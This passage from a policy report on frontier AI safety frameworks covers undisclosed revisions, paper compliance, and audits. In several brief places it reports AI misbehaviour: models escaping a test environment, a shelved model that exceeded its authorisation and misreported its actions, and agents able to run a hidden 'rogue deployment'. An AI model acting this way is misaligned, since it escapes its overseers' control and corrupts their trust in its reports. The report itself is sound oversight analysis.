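| Meta went from not releasing a high-risk model to releasing it with mitigations | The changelog states the old rule and the new one | Announced |
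| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling research and government access from outside, leaving a discretionary clause | Nothing | Silent |

Microsoft's entry tells a reader that the schedule changed but not that the discussions became less frequent. How to treat such cases matters a great deal, so Zhu calculated the rate in two ways:

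Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a framework has 20 commitments. The developer keeps 12 unchanged, weakens five, strengthens one, removes two and adds two, for a total of ten material changes. Its changelog clearly identifies four of them, refers vaguely to three and omits three. The strict rate counts both the vague and the omitted changes, so it is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

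Zhu measured the direction of change separately and left out new commitments because they have no earlier version to compare with. In this example, the developer weakened or removed seven of the eight existing commitments it changed (88%).

### What the developers left out

| Revision | Material changes | Words in the developer's account | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 56% | 15% |
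| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 291 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | | **64%** | **30%** |

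Developers clearly announced roughly a third of the material changes, partly announced another third and did not announce the rest. Longer accounts of the changes were not reliably more informative. DeepMind's 358-word list had the lowest strict rate, but Anthropic's account, which was 40 times as long, also had a below-average rate. Developers that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be confident of this.

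Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. This figure makes the changes look worse than they are because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that developers added. If these count as changes too, the share falls to just under half. The counts also don't show whether a new commitment makes up for a lost one, since a promise to hold an extra meeting and a promise to stop training each count once.

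On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, against 52% of strengthened ones, so developers were better at announcing good news. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. On the lenient measure the gap is small (33% against 30%), because developers usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment but were vague about how it had changed. There were also only 54 strengthened commitments, and several revisions had four or fewer.

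A vague announcement can mislead. DeepMind described its framework's definitions as "sharpened", but one threshold became less precise. Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, defined as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". Without a number or a baseline period, an outsider would find it much harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

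There is no sign that SB 53's duty to justify material changes helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. This difference means little because there were so few revisions and the developers differed between the two periods.

### How far to trust the figures

The largest weakness is that the only person who checked the Claude models' classifications was Zhu, who had designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test. When he re-examined the disputed cases, he moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is more dependable. The lenient rate could easily change again if someone with different judgment reviewed the cases.

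The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a developer describes its changes by topic, splitting one commitment into three creates more changes that it can fail to announce. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer clearly identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The 64% also excludes five of Anthropic's eight revisions, for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. (The study's text gives seven revisions, but its list of versions shows eight.) Zhu left out the redlined revisions because they hid no changes. The one he traced had only five material changes, so including them would probably lower the rate only a little.

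Finally, he had no comparable figure for other regulated documents, and privacy policies might be far worse. An omission from a changelog also doesn't prove concealment, because its writer may have described the changes that seemed important and forgotten the rest.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

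Version 2.2 kept a narrower commitment to pause. If one of Anthropic's models required a higher standard of security, the company would not train others of similar or greater ability without that standard. It would monitor models during training and, if necessary, pause until it had put the standard in place and established that the standard was sufficient. Anthropic also committed to deleting a model's weights in some security cases.

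Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed both. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The nearest equivalent to the old pause applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

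Anthropic explained the decision openly and at length, writing that it preferred to acknowledge the difficulties and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. It wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and argued that the industry as a whole had to deal with the remaining risks. Anthropic has a serious case. If a careful company stops while less careful competitors carry on, the same dangerous models may arrive anyway, and the careful company will no longer be at the frontier. A commitment that a company knows it will break is also worse than none, because other people may rely on it.

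The argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. A pause that applies only while Anthropic is ahead would lapse in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. Anthropic also rewrote the rule before reaching the higher risk levels, which ensured that the old rule would never bind it there. On this view, the earlier versions reassured regulators and the public with a limit that was never going to hold.

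Both arguments can be right. Even if the new policy is more sensible, the episode shows that a developer can withdraw its most important voluntary commitment when circumstances change. SB 53 would not have prevented the withdrawal, because the law requires a developer to follow its current framework but does not require it to keep the old one.

The publicity about the pause also drew attention away from the rest of the revision. Anthropic did not clearly announce 58 material changes. It partly announced 31 of them and did not mention the other 27. One of the unmentioned changes removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no defined threshold yet. Another moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic had also promised to fully assess any model that was notably better in risky areas, which it defined as a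 fourfold increase in effective computing power, or that had received six months of further improvements. It replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic gave the new schedule in its post but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger.

### Justifying a change and listing it

SB 53 requires developers to explain why they made a revision, but a single explanation can cover dozens of changes. For example, "We have made our commitments more realistic" gives a reason for changing each of the 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated in version 3.0, but readers can't tell from it which commitments those were.

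The European code goes further by requiring a changelog of how and why the framework changed. But an entry such as "we updated our evaluation schedule" arguably meets the requirement to explain how, and entries like it left a third of the changes in Zhu's study only partly announced.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A list is much easier to check than a justification. A regulator can rarely prove that a company's stated reason was not its real one, but anyone with both versions of the document can see that the list omits a change or describes a weaker commitment as stronger.

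Such a duty would be useful even though software can compare two public documents in seconds, because the old version may no longer be available. Zhu had to get fourteen of his files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. A redline also marks a corrected comma in the same way as a deleted safeguard. The redline he traced contained 15 blocks of edits, of which nine produced the five material changes, and Anthropic's own texts did not state the direction of two of those changes. A developer's own list would show which edits it judged important, and the developer would be accountable if that judgement was misleading.

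The duty could lead developers to make fewer specific commitments, because they would have to list each one they later weakened. A framework full of "may" and "as appropriate" would need few material revisions and could score very well on the silent revision rate. Similarly, a website that says it "may collect" almost anything seldom needs to tell users when it starts collecting something new. A regulator that requires lists of changes would therefore also have to set a minimum level of detail for the commitments.

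## Compliance on paper inside companies

A safety framework can contain specific commitments and still have little effect on the people who build and release models. Writing a document is quicker and cheaper than changing how staff work, and the document is what outsiders see. Symbolic compliance means having policies, offices and paperwork that show attention to a law while changing little in practice.

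### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory by studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination at work, but it left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman described a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers want to show that they obey a vague law, so they create things people can see, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures.
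2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these structures to one another until every respectable company has them.
3. People start to treat the structures as evidence that a company is fair.
4. Judges and regulators do the same, so the companies' own idea of compliance becomes part of the law.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues tested the last step using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the existence of such structures without examining whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could defeat some claims that a supervisor had harassed a worker if they showed that they had taken reasonable care and that the worker had unreasonably failed to use their complaints procedure. A worker who stayed silent because she expected retaliation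 could therefore lose her case, even if the procedure had never helped anyone.

Edelman did not think all these structures were empty. A complaints office with independent staff and real authority can change how a company treats people, but one without them can produce much the same documents.

Employers needed decades to persuade courts to accept employers' internal structures as compliance. Under frontier AI laws, each developer writes its own standard from the start. But because the developer must follow that standard, a court has a reason to examine what it does in practice if somebody brings a case.

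### Two accounts of privacy offices

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021). He studied privacy staff, lawyers, engineers and vendors of compliance products, largely through interviews, and found that much privacy work had become form-filling.

One example is the privacy impact assessment, in which a company is supposed to identify a new product's risks to users before building it. An assessment can protect people if it shapes the design, but a team can produce the same paperwork after the design is settled. Waldman described privacy officers passing such work to colleagues, law firms and software vendors, all of whom found it easiest to treat the law as a set of things to document. Many of these people sincerely cared about privacy but had come to understand it in terms that suited their employers.

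Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and Britain. They found the strongest corporate privacy offices in Germany and the United States, even though American privacy law looked weak on paper.

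They attributed the American result to a vague law combined with an active regulator. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices had no clear limits, and companies could not be sure what the agency would object to next. Laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also made failures public and expensive. Executives could not manage this risk with a checklist, so they gave privacy officers more resources and a say in strategy. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, privacy officers spent more time on paperwork and had less influence.

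Both accounts start from a vague law, so vagueness alone cannot explain why they differ. They may differ partly because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. These officers probably work at the better companies, and they may overestimate their own influence. Waldman also interviewed engineers, and in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) he reported that privacy officers' ambitious ideas seldom reached the people who designed products. Both sets of interviews could be accurate, because a privacy office can gain staff and status while the products stay the same.

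The regulator's behaviour probably matters more. If a regulator investigates what companies do and punishes practices it dislikes, a company has to think about what might be harmful, but if paperwork satisfies the regulator, the company only has to produce paperwork. Testing this would require comparing product decisions, such as how much data a new feature collects, at similar companies before and after a regulator became more active, because interviews with privacy officers cannot settle the question.

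SB 53 relies on the same combination. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as letting developers design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. If the verification is weak, Waldman's findings are the better guide to the law's likely effects.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

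New York City has tried mandatory AI disclosure with weak verification. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not ban biased tools, but relies on applicants avoiding them and on employers wanting to look fair.

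A few months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for these disclosures as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The bigger problem is that employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city defined as one of three things:

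- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other factor;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Suppose two companies rent the same software to score job applicants. If one treats the score as the most important factor and the other describes it as one of several equal factors, only the first has to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight either company's recruiters give the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

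Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." When a disclosure is missing, the public cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or was never subject to it. Nor can anyone calculate what share of employers comply, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

The audits that did appear were suspiciously good. They report each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry reported that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it.

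Those clients had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Publishing a bad ratio gave evidence to every rejected applicant who might sue for discrimination, while hiding the audit risked a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, if anyone complained. AI developers face a similar choice when a risk assessment finds problems, since a candid summary could help someone who later sues them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

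- The city's consumer agency waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it.
- The agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The agency did not consult the city's own technology office about possible violations.

The agency mostly accepted the documents as they were, which is close to the last step in Edelman's process. It has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

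It is much harder for frontier developers to claim that SB 53 does not cover them, because its thresholds are numerical. But a developer can word its framework to give itself much of the discretion that New York City gave employers.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents about severe risk. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is the company's own policy, which it applies when deciding whether to release a model. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators. This document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European code.

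| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain how OpenAI meets its legal duties | Set OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks |
| Main risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Tiers 1 to 3, but none yet for harmful manipulation | "High" and "Critical" |

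The tiers describe what a model can do. At Tier 2 for loss of control, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether the model is evading human control.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no risk tiers in its system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did rate the later two models under the Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity.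 The Midas Project mainly objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, although OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents similarly when it announced the newer one.

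The framework's wording partly supports each side. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The framework has no tier for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one.

But OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, and publishes details of these assessments when a model launches. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for these models, the summary that SB 53 requires should be public. If it did not, it is hard to see how it followed its framework. The company's best answer may be that the system cards covered loss of control under other headings, such as tests of whether a model can improve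 itself, and a court might accept that.

The missing tiers matter little for cyberattacks, because the new framework defines Tier 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for "Critical", so anyone who has read both can convert Astra's rating into a tier. Astra has no published rating for most of what the new framework includes under loss of control, so readers can't work out its tier there in the same way.

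The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" creates the same problem as New York City's definition of a hiring tool. When a tier is missing, only OpenAI knows whether it skipped the assessment, did it without publishing the result, or decided that a tier was not appropriate.

An earlier dispute also involved vague wording. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this reading wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It set out that interpretation in the system card for the same model, so even if the interpretation was right, OpenAI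 was clarifying its own rule just as the rule became inconvenient.

The new framework changes such a dispute because OpenAI now names it, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that California law requires the company to follow. Breaching only the Preparedness Framework might therefore no longer violate that duty, although a misleading statement about that framework still could. An attorney general might reply that the two documents cannot be separated, since the new one describes them as jointly setting out OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the older one for details of who approves a release.

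This could all happen without bad faith. Zhu borrows an explanation from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the 1986 Challenger disaster. In a specialised organisation, each department may do its own job properly while nobody sees how far the organisation as a whole has drifted from its rules. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, while safety staff lead the writing of system cards. Each group could have done what it thought was required without checking that the tiers in one document appeared in the other. That would be less blameworthy than deliberate evasion, but the published framework would have had just as little effect on the releases.

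### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that it includes an itemised list of changes, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts it, so readers cannot check the list against them. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, in almost the same words as SB 53.

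Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every sentence in a company's safety policy could lead to a fine, its lawyers would remove the ambitious sentences. A separate voluntary policy lets a company commit to more than the law requires and experiment with new methods. But the state can most easily enforce the document the lawyers wrote, and the commitments that attracted public attention may be in the voluntary one.

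A regulator could reduce this problem without forcing the developer to merge its policies by asking for a short table that matches each commitment in the legal document to a test and a release decision. A developer whose two frameworks describe the same work could fill it in within days. Blank rows would show which legal commitments the developer had not put into practice.

### The model OpenAI did not release

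The best evidence that OpenAI's safety work is more than symbolic came two weeks after the Midas Project's allegation. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

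Shelving a flagship model is expensive, and a company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to release it with a reassuring system card. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to shelve the model, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and the company was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' earlier misbehaviour. But even if other considerations helped persuade the executives, a safety team with no influence could not easily have stopped the launch.

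The decision is weaker evidence that disclosure works, because both evaluations concern a model acting outside human control, the subject on which OpenAI had published no tiers. Outsiders could not have predicted from the new framework that these results would stop a release, and they could not have proved a violation if OpenAI had released the model anyway. The company's practice was probably stricter than its published rules, which is the opposite of symbolic compliance. But the public still has to trust the company to make the same choice next time, perhaps when a competitor is about to release something better. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

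In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team received only about 1–2%. Although the pledge was specific, outsiders could not see how much computing power the team was using.

Five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned from OpenAI. According to an AFP story carried in Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. This experience left him unusually well placed to know how the documents related to the work.

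Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI does not take the care he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models.

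The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view as that the problem is the culture, not a missing rule. He did not, as reported in the press, claim that the safety reports were false. One former employee's judgement cannot establish how careful a company is, and the shelved model suggests that the company sometimes puts caution first. Still, a system card can accurately report every test that staff ran and omit that they had too little time to run better ones. The state laws do not require a transparency report to include the time available for testing or any objections from staff.

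OpenAI's new framework commits it to documenting, for each model it releases, why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. Those justifications, together with its records of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, could show whether the risk tiers influenced OpenAI's decisions or existed mainly for regulators to read.

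## How outsiders check that a disclosure is true

Outsiders can compare a company's published documents with each other, but to learn whether a document is true they usually need evidence that the company holds. For example, OpenAI holds the records that would show whether its risk tiers influence its decisions. Privacy regulation used certification, outside assessments and standard labels to address this problem, but each let false or empty assurances through.

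### Failed checks in privacy

Websites paid TRUSTe for its privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites' downloads and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam followed. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

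A seal is most useful to a site that people would otherwise distrust, so dubious sites had a strong reason to apply for TRUSTe's, and its standards did little to keep them out. The Better Business Bureau vetted applicants more strictly, and its rival seal did not attract dubious sites in the same way. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it advertised, and TRUSTe settled.

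In 2012 a US regulator, the FTC, ordered Facebook to hire an independent assessor every two years for twenty years. The accounting firm PwC did the work, and its report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Journalists had reported during that period, in December 2015, that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held Facebook users' data that a researcher had gathered through a quiz app. Facebook later estimated that the data collection affected up to 87 million people.

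An assessment is weaker than an audit. Megan Gray, a lawyer, pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that an assessor could test a company against controls the company had chosen and rely on what its managers said about them. PwC could therefore report accurately that the controls worked as described, even if they were the wrong controls. When the FTC settled with Facebook again in 2019, it gained the power to approve the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's statements.

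Apple introduced its privacy labels with hardly any checks on their accuracy. Since December 2020, developers have filled in a form stating what data each app collects, and Apple displays the answers in its App Store. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) recorded what 1,687 apps transmitted after being opened and left untouched. At least 276 sent data that their labels did not declare. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) also examined apps' code. About four in five of the apps that claimed to collect nothing contained a tracking library, which is ready-made software that can report on users. An app may contain a library without using it, but the traffic results also suggest that many labels are inaccurate. Apple told users, in small print, that it had not verified the labels.

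| Check | Who paid | What the checker saw | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | The website | Mainly the site's policy and its own answers | Meeting TRUSTe's undemanding standard |
| Facebook assessments | Facebook | Largely what managers described | Facebook's chosen controls working as described |
| Apple's labels | Nobody, before publication | The developer's form | A completed form |

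Researchers caught the false labels because they could run the apps on their own phones and record what the apps sent. They could not follow the data once it reached a company's servers. Most of what a safety framework describes, such as who reviewed the test results and how staff use unreleased models, also happens inside the company.

### Audits in the AI laws

Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory audits and dropped them. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee added yearly audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the young AI-auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had removed them by September, which a later Assembly analysis attributes to opposition. The final law instead requires large developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

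New York's bill originally required large developers to retain an auditor and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill no longer included that requirement when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, published that month.

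California's own expert panel had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient," citing the way tobacco companies distorted the evidence about smoking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the panel and argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

Illinois kept its audit requirement, and the audits begin in January 2028. As at Facebook, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason not to offend the company.

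The auditor should see much more than Facebook's assessor had to. The Senate-passed bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must describe its methods and what it reviewed, explain any material departure from the law, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The assessment of internal controls could expose symbolic compliance if the auditor takes it seriously.

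A developer passes the audit if it has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. A vague framework therefore makes passing easier. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example "we may also solicit external expert input", which leaves an auditor nothing to test. The developer also redacts and publishes the auditor's report, and must send the state the redacted copy. If the auditor thinks a redaction hides the main finding, the bill gives them no right to publish that finding.

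Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These experts don't depend on the developer for future contracts, but the power only helps if the Commission has enough skilled people to use it.

The European code also asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two exceptions, one for models similar to those already considered safe and one for developers that can't find adequate experts. The second exception gives developers little reason to search hard, since a shortage of evaluators excuses them from outside evaluation.

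### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. One of them, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary system for recognising "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. These organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

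AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), this means an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

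The enacted law is weaker than its drafts. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have started in 2027. It would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, and otherwise relies on a general ban on interests that would impair their independence. An auditor could perhaps apply for a job with the client within days of signing a favourable report.

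The dates fit together badly. The first Illinois audits are due a year before California's registry has to open, so auditors may establish their habits before any state has a list of who is fit to do the work. MLex (2026) nevertheless sees the two laws as infrastructure for future audit requirements. California has already created one such requirement, for child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). (The governor's office called the auditor laws the first in the nation, but WilmerHale counts Connecticut and Virginia ahead of California.)

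### What a thorough audit needs

An "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's answers to searching its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At level 1, which they considered the best of existing practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company. Level 4, the highest, would let them rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4, which need new technical methods as well as more access. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 for frontier AI in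 general and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

The access they recommend includes the inner workings of models, training processes, interviews with staff, and records of how the company makes decisions and allocates its computing power. With those records, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge to give a safety team computing power.

Brundage and colleagues also propose stronger safeguards for independence than Illinois or California adopted. Companies and auditors would disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. They also want researchers to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

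Audit findings should also expire. A developer can change a model, or the software around it, within days of an inspection, so the audit report should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A yearly audit would therefore be too slow on its own, because an auditor's approval of a company's monitoring in January is little evidence about a model the company starts using in June.

### METR's report on four developers

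METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has shown what outsiders can learn when companies cooperate. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. To assess whether these agents might deliberately cause harm within the companies, METR looked for means (what the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get away with it).

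The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also shared confidential information, such as how they used the models. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing. Under the state laws, a developer would send its own assessment of that risk to a state agency in confidence.

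METR avoided the main weaknesses of the privacy checks. It is funded by donations, so it did not need the companies' fees. It also chose the question it would answer, so a company could not pass by following a framework it had written for itself.

The companies kept some control over publication. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the confidential evidence METR used in public, according to a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers can't see what was redacted, but such a statement lets them learn from someone outside the company whether it matters. Illinois could require the same statement from its auditors at almost no cost.

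Still, the exercise was voluntary and examined one kind of risk. Any of the four companies could refuse to take part again, and METR needs their goodwill to repeat it. Needing their goodwill is different from being paid a fee, but it could also discourage harsh findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

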